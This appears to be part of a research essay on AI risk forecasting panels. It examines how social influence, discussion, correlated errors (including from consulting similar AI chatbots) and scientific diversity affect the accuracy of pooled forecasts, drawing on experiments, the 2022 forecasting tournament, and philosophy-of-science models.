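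In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) repeated the test on questions that divide Americans by party, with Democrats and Republicans in separate networks. Both groups became more accurate, and the gap between them shrank. The questions had factual answers that people could partly know, such as the number of undocumented immigrants in the United States.

The 2020 study gives a reason to be cautious about both results. It pooled three earlier experiments in which people exchanged only numbers, and found that the crowd's mean had improved in 61% of cases. It then tested 4,000 new people in groups of 20. In half the groups, members saw one another's estimates and revised their own four times. In the other half, they chatted for three minutes. Only 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers improved. As in the earlier experiments, groups improved when their more accurate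 members moved less and got worse when their less accurate members did. Evenly spread influence therefore isn't enough, because the result also depends on whether the people who move least are accurate.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes relying more on people who resist changing their estimates, because their stubbornness may be a clue to what they know. This would help only where stubborn people tend to know more. Knowing directly who is accurate is safer. According to National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*, a researcher named King found that a crowd did worse when people saw random guesses from others, but recovered when he showed them the best guess so far. King could identify the best guess only because he knew the answer.

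### Why talkative people matter

In a discussion, anyone can become the central person by talking a lot. Becker and colleagues therefore expected the result to depend on how many people's initial estimates are on the same side of the mean as the truth. Suppose four people say 10, 20, 30 and 100, so their mean is 40. If the truth is 25, three of the four are on the same side as the truth, and whoever dominates the conversation will probably pull the mean toward it. If the truth is 60, only the person who said 100 is on that side, and the conversation will probably make the mean less accurate.

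The table shows how often discussion made a group's mean more accurate.

| Data | Most members on the truth's side of the mean | Most on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Gürçay's groups | 66% | 36% |
| The new experiment | 69% | 40% |

When groups exchanged only numbers, which side most people were on made little difference. The earlier experiments mostly used questions where the majority was on the right side (63% of cases against 29%), so they probably made social influence look more helpful than it generally is.

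Talkative people did seem to lead the discussions. Groups were significantly more likely to improve if the first estimate of the person who sent the most messages was on the same side of the mean as the true answer. But how much people talked had almost no correlation with how accurate they were in either dataset. The researchers recommend getting everyone to contribute equally, or splitting a large panel into small groups with overlapping members.

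### Small groups that reason together

Small discussion groups have produced some of the largest gains in accuracy. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* reports that the average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

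Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in online chatrooms, where they could read the conversations. The earlier researchers had no records of what their groups said. The first chatroom study had 500 people in groups of four. The average of eight groups' agreed answers (32 people in total) was more accurate than the average of 32 people's separate answers.

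The researchers had ten people read the conversations and rate how each group reached its answer. Some groups mostly shared and combined their first guesses. For instance, four people who guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 meters tall might drop the extremes and settle on 350. Other groups worked out a new answer by breaking the question into parts. They might decide that the tower is as tall as a building of 100 floors, each 3.5 meters high, and also arrive at 350, which is close to the real height of 324 meters.

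Groups that broke questions into parts had smaller errors, and groups that swapped estimates had larger ones, though both correlations were weak (−0.20 and 0.16). The two sorts of groups had been equally accurate before they talked, which makes it less likely that some groups broke the problem down more easily because they already knew more about towers. In a second study, with 240 people, the researchers told some groups to break the problem down and others to combine their guesses, and the groups that broke it down did better. A third study found that breaking the problem down helped more when people did it together than when they did it alone.

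People in these groups contributed about equally whatever their accuracy or confidence, so the groups don't seem to have succeeded by following their best member. They also produced information that wasn't in anyone's first answer. Any weighted average falls within the range of people's initial estimates, but a group that works out how many floors a tower has can arrive at a number outside that range.

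That doesn't mean sharing numbers is useless or conversation is always better. Three minutes of chat among 20 people improved the mean in 54% of Becker and colleagues' groups, again no better than chance. Groups of four or five that must agree on an answer may be more likely to work through a problem than 20 strangers in a chatroom.

If an organizer shares estimates, the format may not matter much. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* that people's accuracy improved by similar amounts whether they saw other people's estimates separately or as an average.

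### What happens when people answer in turn

In all these experiments, people wrote down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021), people instead took turns choosing between two answers, without first recording their own. The majority was wrong more often when people could see how many others had already picked each answer, because early mistakes spread to later choices, as in a cascade. Seeing these counts nevertheless made individuals more accurate.

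In a second experiment, with larger groups on the internet, people eventually corrected the early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities persisted on difficult ones.

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2020) found the same split outside the laboratory, on Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings. Users who looked at more of the site's information, including other people's forecasts, relied less on their own knowledge. Their forecasts improved, but the site's consensus got worse. Since people who look things up may differ from people who don't, the researchers also worked with the site to hide others' forecasts for randomly chosen stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when forecasters couldn't see one another's numbers, and Estimize stopped showing them until users had made their own forecasts.

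Individual forecasts can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose ten forecasters each have one piece of evidence, with independent errors of variance σ². If they forecast without seeing one another's answers, each forecast has an error variance of σ², and their mean has an error variance of 0.10σ².

Now suppose they forecast in turn. Each person works out the evidence behind the earlier forecasts, adds her own, and reports the average of it all. The second forecast is an average of two pieces of evidence, the third of three, and so on. The average variance of the individual forecasts is

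σ² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.29σ²

The average forecaster's error variance falls by about 71%. But the first person's evidence now affects all ten forecasts and gets 29% of the weight in their mean, while the last person's affects only one forecast and gets 1%. This uneven weighting raises the variance of the mean to 0.17σ², about 71% more than when they forecast separately.

| | Average forecaster's error variance | Error variance of the mean |
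|---|---|---|
| Forecasting separately | 1.00σ² | 0.10σ² |
| Forecasting in turn | 0.29σ² | 0.17σ² |

In this example, the group hasn't lost any information, because the last forecast includes all ten pieces of evidence. Using that forecast alone would work as well as averaging ten separate ones. The error comes from averaging forecasts that already incorporate earlier ones. But real forecasters can't reliably work out what evidence other people had, so some of it does get lost, and an organizer can't fix the problem by taking the last answer.

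### Forecasting teams

The best evidence that teamwork improves real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US government. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) analyzed forecasts by 982 people whom the project had randomly assigned to work alone or in online teams of 12 to 15. Team members could discuss the questions but entered their own forecasts.

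Ordinary teams did only slightly better than people working alone. Top teams, made up of the previous year's best 2% of forecasters, did much better. That could be because they had better members, so the researchers compared people who had just qualified for an invitation to a top team with people who had just missed it. The two groups had been about equally good, but those who were invited scored about a quarter of a standard deviation better the next year.

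Joining a top team seems to have helped, but it's unclear how much of the benefit came from discussion. Members of top teams also received training in avoiding biases and judging probabilities, and being invited may have made them try harder. Horowitz and colleagues point out that some ordinary teams had the same training, so training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. They also found that successful teams cooperated more and discussed probabilities more explicitly.

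These scores again measure individuals' forecasts. Part of the gain could come from weaker members copying stronger ones, which wouldn't necessarily improve the team's combined forecast. Copying was also unusually safe in this tournament because questions resolved regularly and team members could see how accurate each teammate had been.

Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, tested whether it matters how much the views of a forecaster's teammates differ. In the study, 518 members of the public forecast measures such as carbon dioxide levels, the US poverty rate and the number of armed conflicts. They then saw forecasts and reasons from five fictional teammates, which Chen had adapted from real experts' answers, and could revise their own forecasts. Each participant saw either five similar views or five different ones.

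Neither set of views had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants used only 9.7% of their chances to revise a forecast when their teammates agreed and 6.7% when they didn't, so the views had little opportunity to help or harm. Most of the error also came from mistakes the two groups shared. For example, the actual poverty rate was 11.6%, but the average forecast was 12.3% before participants saw their teammates' views and 12.1% or 12.3% afterwards, depending on the group.

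People revised more often when their teammates agreed, although five similar arguments contain less information than five different ones. Chen suggests that this was partly conformity. He also mentions an earlier experiment in which Pescetelli and colleagues found that diversity made groups of about 25 people more accurate and groups of about five less accurate.

### The shape of the first estimates

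Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) argue in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that concentrated influence often helps a crowd when the first estimates are very skewed. They reanalyzed four of the experiments above (the Zurich study, the two network studies and Gürçay's), which together had 2,885 participants in 99 groups. Groups were more likely to improve after social contact if a question had produced a few enormous guesses, and more likely to get worse if the guesses were spread evenly around the middle.

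Suppose the truth is 100. Nine people say 80 and one says 2,000, so their mean is 272. One person, chosen at random, then gets a third of the weight, and the group's mean gets the other two-thirds. Nine times out of ten, that person said 80, and the group's estimate falls to 208. A random person is rarely the one with the wild guess, so giving her more influence usually pulls the group's estimate back towards sensible numbers.

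But in the tenth case, the person who said 2,000 gets the extra weight and the estimate jumps to 848. The group improves 90% of the time, but its average squared error more than doubles, from about 29,600 to about 66,400. More generally, giving a random person an extra share w of the weight always adds w² times the variance of the estimates to the expected squared error. Like Becker and colleagues, Almaatouq and colleagues mainly measure how often groups improve, and they acknowledge that other measures can lead to different results.

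Taking the median is a safer way to handle wild guesses. In this example the median is 80, which is closer to the truth than the group's estimate with or without an influential member. The 2022 study therefore explains well why experiments on influence disagree, but it gives little reason to let one person dominate a panel.

### What this means for AI risk panels

The AI panels of 2022 and 2023 had several of the conditions that make social influence safe. Participants forecast privately first and shared reasons as well as numbers. The 2023 participants also talked mostly in pairs, which makes it hard for one person to sway everybody. The 2022 teams were more exposed to talkative members because they argued in shared comment threads and voted on which comments were most useful. Unlike members of the Good Judgment Project's teams, participants in these panels could not see who among them had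 done well on similar questions.

The 2023 forecasts were very skewed, with a mean of about 14.5% and a median of 3.5%. At least 12 of the 22 panelists were below the mean, including all eleven skeptics and at least one concerned participant. If a random panelist had gained extra influence, they would therefore have been more likely to pull the mean down than up, whatever the evidence supported. The mean did fall, but the people who lowered their forecasts mostly gave other reasons.

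With trivia questions, there is a good case for pulling a skewed crowd's estimates towards the typical one, because the highest are often mistakes or wild guesses. The high forecasts on the AI panel, however, came from people who knew the subject. Those forecasts may be wrong, but they aren't wild guesses like 100,000 murders in Switzerland.

It is also harder to break down the problem of estimating AI risk than that of estimating the Eiffel Tower's height. A group can agree that a floor is about 3.5 meters high because everyone has been inside a building. The AI camps tried something similar when they looked for cruxes, but even one of the best they found would have barely narrowed the gap between them.

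The AI panelists were reluctant to change their forecasts, which limited how much they could harm or improve one another's accuracy. The 2023 panel's mean forecast changed so little that even if conformity caused all of the change, it can't have made the combined forecast much worse. Herding is a larger risk before such a panel meets. Many AI researchers already know the forecasts of prominent colleagues when they first write down their own, much as Estimize's users saw other people's estimates before the site hid them, and collecting forecasts privately in a tournament can't undo that exposure.

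## Are the errors in AI forecasting panels independent?

The errors are only partly independent. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made different enough mistakes that combining their forecasts helped a lot. But on AI progress, superforecasters and experts were wrong in the same direction, so averaging the two groups' forecasts would have helped very little.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. The questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened. MATH has high school math contest problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

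| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' squared error was 0.955 and the experts' was 0.835, for an average of 0.895. The mean of the two forecasts is about 5.5%, and its squared error is 0.894, so the groups' disagreement reduced the error by only 0.001. The experts thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups gave it a low probability, so their errors were nearly the same.

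A single surprise like this is weak evidence of a shared bias, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely looks wrong in the same direction, including people who estimated its probability well. Four surprises are stronger evidence, but not four times as strong, because the same improvement in AI models caused all of them. Someone who failed to foresee that improvement would probably have missed all four.

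Better evidence comes from people outside the tournament, who made the same mistake separately. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which superforecasters predicted the best AI scores for June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU and about 13% on MATH, but the actual scores were 68% and 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH. AI researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought AI was years away from being able to write an essay for a high school history class, but it could do so within months.

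Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, though. Researchers surveyed by the same team in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language. Forecasters can also learn from a shared mistake. After the 2021 contest, Steinhardt made new predictions for July 2023, and the actual scores fell near the middle of his ranges.

Both groups in the tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million and 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

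The hydrogen price and the carbon capture total both fell outside the range between the two groups' medians, so no weighted average of the medians could have matched them. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. That made the experts more accurate about AI, where change was fast, and less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow.

### What the scores say about the two camps

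The Forecasting Research Institute picked out these results because they were among the most surprising. Over all 38 questions, the median forecast beat the average forecaster by about one standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that puts the median ahead of about 84% of the people whose forecasts went into it. Many of their errors must therefore have canceled out.

The errors that remained were still fairly large. The Institute compared the forecasts with two simple algorithms, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm but didn't beat the trend algorithm. With dozens of forecasters on a question, averaging removes most of the independent error, so what remains is mainly shared error and unpredictability.

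Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. A statistically insignificant 0.18 standard deviations separated the best and worst groups in the tournament, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Equal accuracy is good for a panel if the groups make different mistakes, and they may well have done so across the full set of questions. The published summary doesn't include the correlation between their errors.

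The scores also don't show which camp to believe about extinction. The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. Short-run skill may be unrelated to skill at judging such risks. But 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which pushes correlations toward zero, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

The experts gave the four AI results two and a half times as much probability, but that is a weak reason to trust them on AI risk, because the two camps in the 2023 collaboration hardly disagreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them for the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median skeptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%.

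The camps did disagree about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned camp's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. A skeptic who finds that she underestimated AI progress by a wide margin has some reason to move her date earlier, and that should usually raise her forecast for 2100 a little. But she can't infer from this whether such an AI would want to kill anyone or be able to.

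### The cost of training the largest AI model

On one question, discussion seems to have moved the experts away from the truth. The tournament asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. A reader who checked the tournament report wrote in a comment under the Planned Obsolescence post that the experts had started well above the superforecasters. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs slightly.

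Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives final median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts. For 2030, both groups expected between $100 million and $180 million.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost about $490 million. It multiplied an estimated 246 million hours of chip time by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The hours are uncertain because they depend on vague public statements from xAI. But unless Epoch's estimate is nearly three times too high, Grok 4 cost more than the top of the range for 2030. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 and reports that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

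The groups therefore converged, as the superforecasters moved towards the actual outcome and the experts moved away from it. The reader thought that even the experts' first forecasts looked too low, in which case discussion made their error larger.

The teams' written explanations suggest that conformity wasn't the only cause. At least two teams argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Three thought a shortage of training text would limit spending, and two of these cited the same DeepMind research on how much data large models need. Other arguments were that technology companies were cutting costs and that recent spending was "just researchers showing off". Forecasters who gave higher figures based them on what large companies could afford.

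Several of the arguments for low forecasts were reasonable in 2022, which may be why separate teams made them. Forecasters who had read the same research could make the same mistake without copying anyone's number. But a team's explanation doesn't show why any particular expert lowered her forecast, so some experts may simply have given in to their teammates.

Later estimates contradict the claim that costs had levelled off. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, doubling about every nine and a half months, whereas the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling time of 8.4 years. The companies also didn't cut back for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though much of that money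 goes on things other than a single training run.

Some people were wrong in the other direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Judging by Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, that was about twice the actual cost, whereas the medians of both groups in the tournament were too low. Some forecasters in the tournament followed Cotra's reasoning, but a median doesn't depend on how far above it the highest forecasts are.

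The answers to this question are weak evidence about experts in general. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question of this kind, compared with 14 to 21 experts, only five or six of whom specialized in AI. Most of the experts knew more about pandemics, nuclear war or general existential risk than about AI. With so few experts, their median could also have fallen partly because some people with higher forecasts dropped out.

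It is also a single case that people noticed because the outcome was striking. In a tournament with 172 questions, discussion will make some group's forecasts worse on some of them, even if it usually helps. A fair test would compare everyone's private forecasts with their revised ones on all 38 resolved questions. The organizers have the data, but the Institute's summary of the results omits this comparison, and nobody else seems to have published it.

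Such a comparison would have to account for timing. People made their revised forecasts later, after seeing more news, so those forecasts should be slightly more accurate even if discussion is useless. The comparison would also have to include only people who stayed to the end. For now, nobody can say whether the tournament's discussions made its short-run forecasts better or worse overall.

### Why people in the same camp may share mistakes

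Nobody can measure how correlated the errors were within the camps of the 2023 collaboration, because the right answer to its main question is unknown. But there are several reasons to expect people in the same camp to make similar mistakes.

The organizers found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which concern about AI is common. People from the same community are likely to have read the same authors and first encountered the arguments in similar form. If one of those arguments has a flaw that readers tend to miss, many of the concerned participants will have missed it.

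The skeptics, most of them superforecasters, had even more in common. They had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, so their private forecasts in 2023 came after months of reading what other superforecasters thought about the same subject.

The way the organizers chose the skeptics also affects the skeptics' errors. Everyone in that camp had given a forecast below 1%. If the right forecast was 5%, all eleven started too low, and averaging their forecasts couldn't have corrected that. The concerned camp has the opposite problem if the right forecast was 1%, because its lowest first forecast was 4%. An even split between camps can offset some of these errors, but only if the right answer is between the two camps' forecasts. On hydrogen and carbon capture, the right answer wasn't between the superforecasters' forecasts and the experts' forecasts.

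Each camp also started from its own view of the world. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. The concerned camp thought more about what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Assuming slow change would have worked well on much of the 2022 tournament, where an algorithm that predicted no change did better than most people, but it would have worked badly on AI. If that assumption is also wrong about AI risk, most of the skeptics share the error, and the same is true of the concerned camp if its comparison with other species is wrong.

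Panelists may also follow one another, since both camps expected to learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. Treating a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence is more respectable than simply deferring, but either way the panelists' errors become less independent, because when a trusted colleague misreads the evidence, everyone who updates because of her will be wrong too.

Still, first forecasts within the concerned camp ranged from 4% to at least 60%, which is a lot of disagreement for people from one community. Its members might have read the same things and shared a general outlook but weighed the arguments quite differently.

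Some observers suspect superforecasters of groupthink. One person who commented on the training-cost question had found that they seemed to defer to one another a lot, and thought this made sense because deferring to superforecasters is a good way to do well in tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* suggests instead that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than domain experts. Neither the commenter nor the paper offers a measurement of groupthink. The training-cost question doesn't settle the disagreement, because the superforecasters moved in the right direction after discussion, but not nearly far enough.

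If superforecasters do defer to one another, this is much safer on the kinds of questions that earned them their reputation. The same source acknowledges limited evidence of their accuracy on technical subjects such as AI, or on long-range questions. A panelist who defers to colleagues with excellent records on elections and wars may be copying people who know no more about AI than she does.

Errors don't need to be highly correlated to matter. If errors within each camp had a correlation of 0.6, a camp's eleven members would be only as informative as about 1.6 independent forecasters. Both camps together would be equivalent to about three, even if the errors of one camp were uncorrelated with those of the other. The real correlation within camps could be higher or much lower.

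### AI tools as a shared source of error

AI chatbots can't have caused the mistakes in the 2022 tournament, because it closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In later panels, forecasters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they consult the same AI model. Consulting different models would help only if those models make different mistakes.

The models in AI forecasting panels seem to make very similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes. Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models might have known the answers. When the questions where this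 seemed likely were left out, the average correlation was 0.78.

Three models with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, although Spiro puts the figure at 1.3. He contrasts the correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier studies found among human forecasters.

This overstates how alike the models' reasoning is. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two people who have never met forecast 50% on every question. Their errors will be identical, giving a correlation of 1, even though neither has influenced the other and both may be judging the questions well. Part of any correlation measured this way comes from events being hard to predict.

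The Metaculus crowd was far more accurate than the models, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. As a rough correction, if 0.084 of each model's squared error came from events that nobody could have predicted, the correlation between the rest of their errors would be about 0.5. Three models would then be worth about one and a half independent ones. That is still few, but it makes the gap in correlation between models and people look smaller, unless the earlier studies of people measured correlation in the same way.

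Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out, and compared the crowd's forecasts from before November 2022 with those from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts. But the models' forecasts also tended to point towards the right answer, and people could have moved that way because of the news. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved about 2% of the distance to the models' forecasts, which was not significantly different from zero.

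The result is compatible with anything from no influence to about 7% of the distance. Even if the true figure was the 2% he found, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The timing is a bigger problem, because February 2023 was only about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters could have come to rely on it. Spiro also got the models' forecasts from systems that people couldn't use until later. We can therefore learn very little from the study about forecasters who have used AI daily for years.

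He also compared the subjects on which people and models were most biased. On questions from before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points. He concludes that the models learned these biases from people. If so, asking an AI would tend to confirm a forecaster's mistakes instead of correcting them. His explanation is plausible but has little evidence so far, because the comparison covers only five subjects and includes just 16 technology questions from that period.

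Newer models also make similar mistakes. Aitchison and colleagues found that the strongest unmodified models they tested made highly correlated forecasts. Only Grok 4 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training made forecasts that were less correlated with the rest.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on future events. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the average of the 15 forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time.

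Douven reduced the error to 0.241 by using a statistical method that learned how much weight to give each model from 160 earlier questions. Models tended to get more weight if their errors differed from the others' (a correlation of 0.48), while their accuracy made almost no difference. This fits the theory that a crowd gains from people who make different mistakes, but 15 models are too few to be confident in a correlation of that size. Nine models got negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when they called an event more likely. Methods like this often produce odd weights when the forecasts are very similar, so the individual weights probably don't mean much.

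The models in this study couldn't search the internet, and they all lacked news from after their training. Some of their shared error therefore came from missing news, and a model that can look things up might avoid that part. Missing news doesn't explain all of the error, because when Douven compared the models with the market's prices from around the time their training ended, the market's squared error was still only about half that of the models' average.

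Using better models may not make errors more independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found errors are more correlated among more capable models. None of this work measures the strongest models of late 2026, which could be more accurate than earlier models and still make the same errors as one another.

When panelists consult the same AI, each can become more accurate while their average forecast becomes less accurate. Suppose twenty forecasters have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Each then consults an AI model that is as accurate as they are, with errors independent of theirs, and gives its forecast a weight of 30%. The standard deviation of each person's error falls to 7.6 points, but that of the mean's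 error rises to 3.4 because all twenty forecasts now share the AI's error.

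## What pattern of updating should an ideal AI risk panel show?

Members of an ideal panel should change their forecasts when they learn something, but those forecasts needn't converge. Two people can reason perfectly, learn the same important fact, and end up further apart. It is therefore more useful to check who changed their forecasts, what they had just learned, and whether they had said beforehand that it would change their minds.

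The way of updating that is best for each panelist may not be best for the panel. A forecaster usually becomes more accurate by drawing on other people's judgments, but if everyone does this, the panel can lose much of the benefit of having many members. Philosophers of science have studied a similar tension in groups of researchers.

### When sensible scientists make a badly run community

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, discusses the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted it in 1774, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favored phlogiston by 51% to 49% until noon on April 23, 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures. If all chemists followed the evidence exactly, they would all abandon phlogiston as soon as they heard the news. Each of them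 would be reasoning well, but nobody would be left to find out whether a theory that was only slightly behind could recover.

Kitcher thinks it was good for chemistry that Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable. A few geologists likewise kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. Other scientists benefited from having both theories properly tested, even though only continental drift turned out to be right.

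He also gives a mathematical version, in which chemists choose between two methods of working out a molecule's structure. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose there are twenty chemists, k is 0.5, and p is 50% for the better method and 30% for the other. Suppose also that at most one of the methods can work. If all twenty choose the better method, they have a 50% chance of success. If eleven choose it and nine choose the other, they have a 79% chance, because a method with ten people working on it gains almost nothing from an eleventh.

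The chemists don't have to be altruistic to split up like this. If each wants to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it, some will choose the less crowded method. In this example they would settle at thirteen and seven, which also gives them about a 79% chance.

Researchers can also abandon a good idea too early because they all hear about the same misleading result. In 1954, a study found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that doesn't show these bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

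The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this kind of mistake in 2010. His simulated scientists repeatedly chose between two methods and saw some or all of their colleagues' results. Groups whose members all saw each other's results were more likely to settle on the worse method, because a run of bad luck could put the whole group off the better one. Groups did better if their members saw fewer results or started with strong opinions that took longer to change. But when Zollman combined strong opinions with limited information, groups often stayed divided long after they should have agreed.

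Disagreement has to last long enough for people to test the alternatives, but not forever. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) warns that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, proved that a good method for one person can be a bad method for a group, and vice versa. In their model, scientists repeatedly choose a theory to test, learning from their own results and their neighbors'. A method succeeds if the chance of testing a best theory approaches 100% in the long run.

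A scientist working alone can succeed by usually testing the theory that has done best so far and occasionally trying another at random. The same strategy can fail in a group if people try fewer alternatives the more colleagues they have, since the whole group may settle on a theory too soon. Suppose instead that each scientist has a favorite theory, which she returns to less and less often, and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best. Any of these scientists might fail alone, but together they succeed as long as every theory is somebody's favorite. They also adopt a rival theory when their colleagues get good results with it.

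Individual and group rationality don't always conflict, though. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved that if each person's method works whatever her colleagues do, a connected group of such people will succeed too. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge skepticism about claims that some real group was rational although its members weren't. They think that information cascades, a prominent example, are easier to understand as a form of cooperation. A scientist who works on an unpopular theory so that somebody tests it isn't being irrational if she wants the community to find the truth.

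### Should a panelist hold still for the panel's sake?

These models are a good reason to fund research on both camps' ideas about AI, but a weak reason for a panelist to keep her forecast unchanged. In the models, a theory that nobody tests produces no evidence, so a group that abandons the right theory may never find out that it was right. But if a skeptic raises her forecast from 0.1% to 3%, researchers can still run the same experiments on AI.

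Convergence could do harm if it changed what people investigate. A panel that came to agree that AI is safe might stop looking for signs of danger. But people can prevent this by continuing to investigate possibilities they consider unlikely, without exaggerating their belief in them.

A panelist would also be insincere if she reported a forecast she no longer believes. Suppose the debate has persuaded a skeptic that the risk is 3%, but she still says 0.1% because she thinks the panel needs dissent. Readers will take 0.1% as her opinion and have no way of knowing they should correct it. Her false report will also lower the panel's revised mean.

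Kitcher considers separating what scientists believe from what they work on. He points out that a scientist who cares only about acquiring true beliefs herself should work on the theory she thinks is more likely, but that working on the less likely one makes sense once she cares about what the community will learn. He even allows that a community might sometimes need a member to believe an inferior theory.

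A forecasting panel doesn't need anyone to do that, because panelists can report two forecasts. The skeptic can honestly give 0.1% as her private forecast and 3% as her revised one. This lets her learn as much as possible from the other panelists, and the panel still has everyone's private forecasts if the revised ones turn out to be mostly copies of one another.

### Signs that people are updating well

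A panelist should change her forecast when she learns new reasons or facts. Someone else's forecast can be a new fact if she trusts that person and didn't already know their opinion, but hearing the same number again shouldn't move her a second time. The clearest evidence of what moved her would be three forecasts, made before she saw other people's numbers, after she saw them, and after she read their reasons. The 2023 collaboration's published results mainly compare first and final forecasts and report people's explanations of any change.

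One concerned participant explained that she went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking AI risk seriously to an extent that exceeded "(fairly high) expectations". This is the right way to use news, since her first forecast should already have included whatever she expected, and only the surprise should change it. But people can also change a forecast for one reason and write down another, so an explanation is more convincing if they said in advance what would change their minds.

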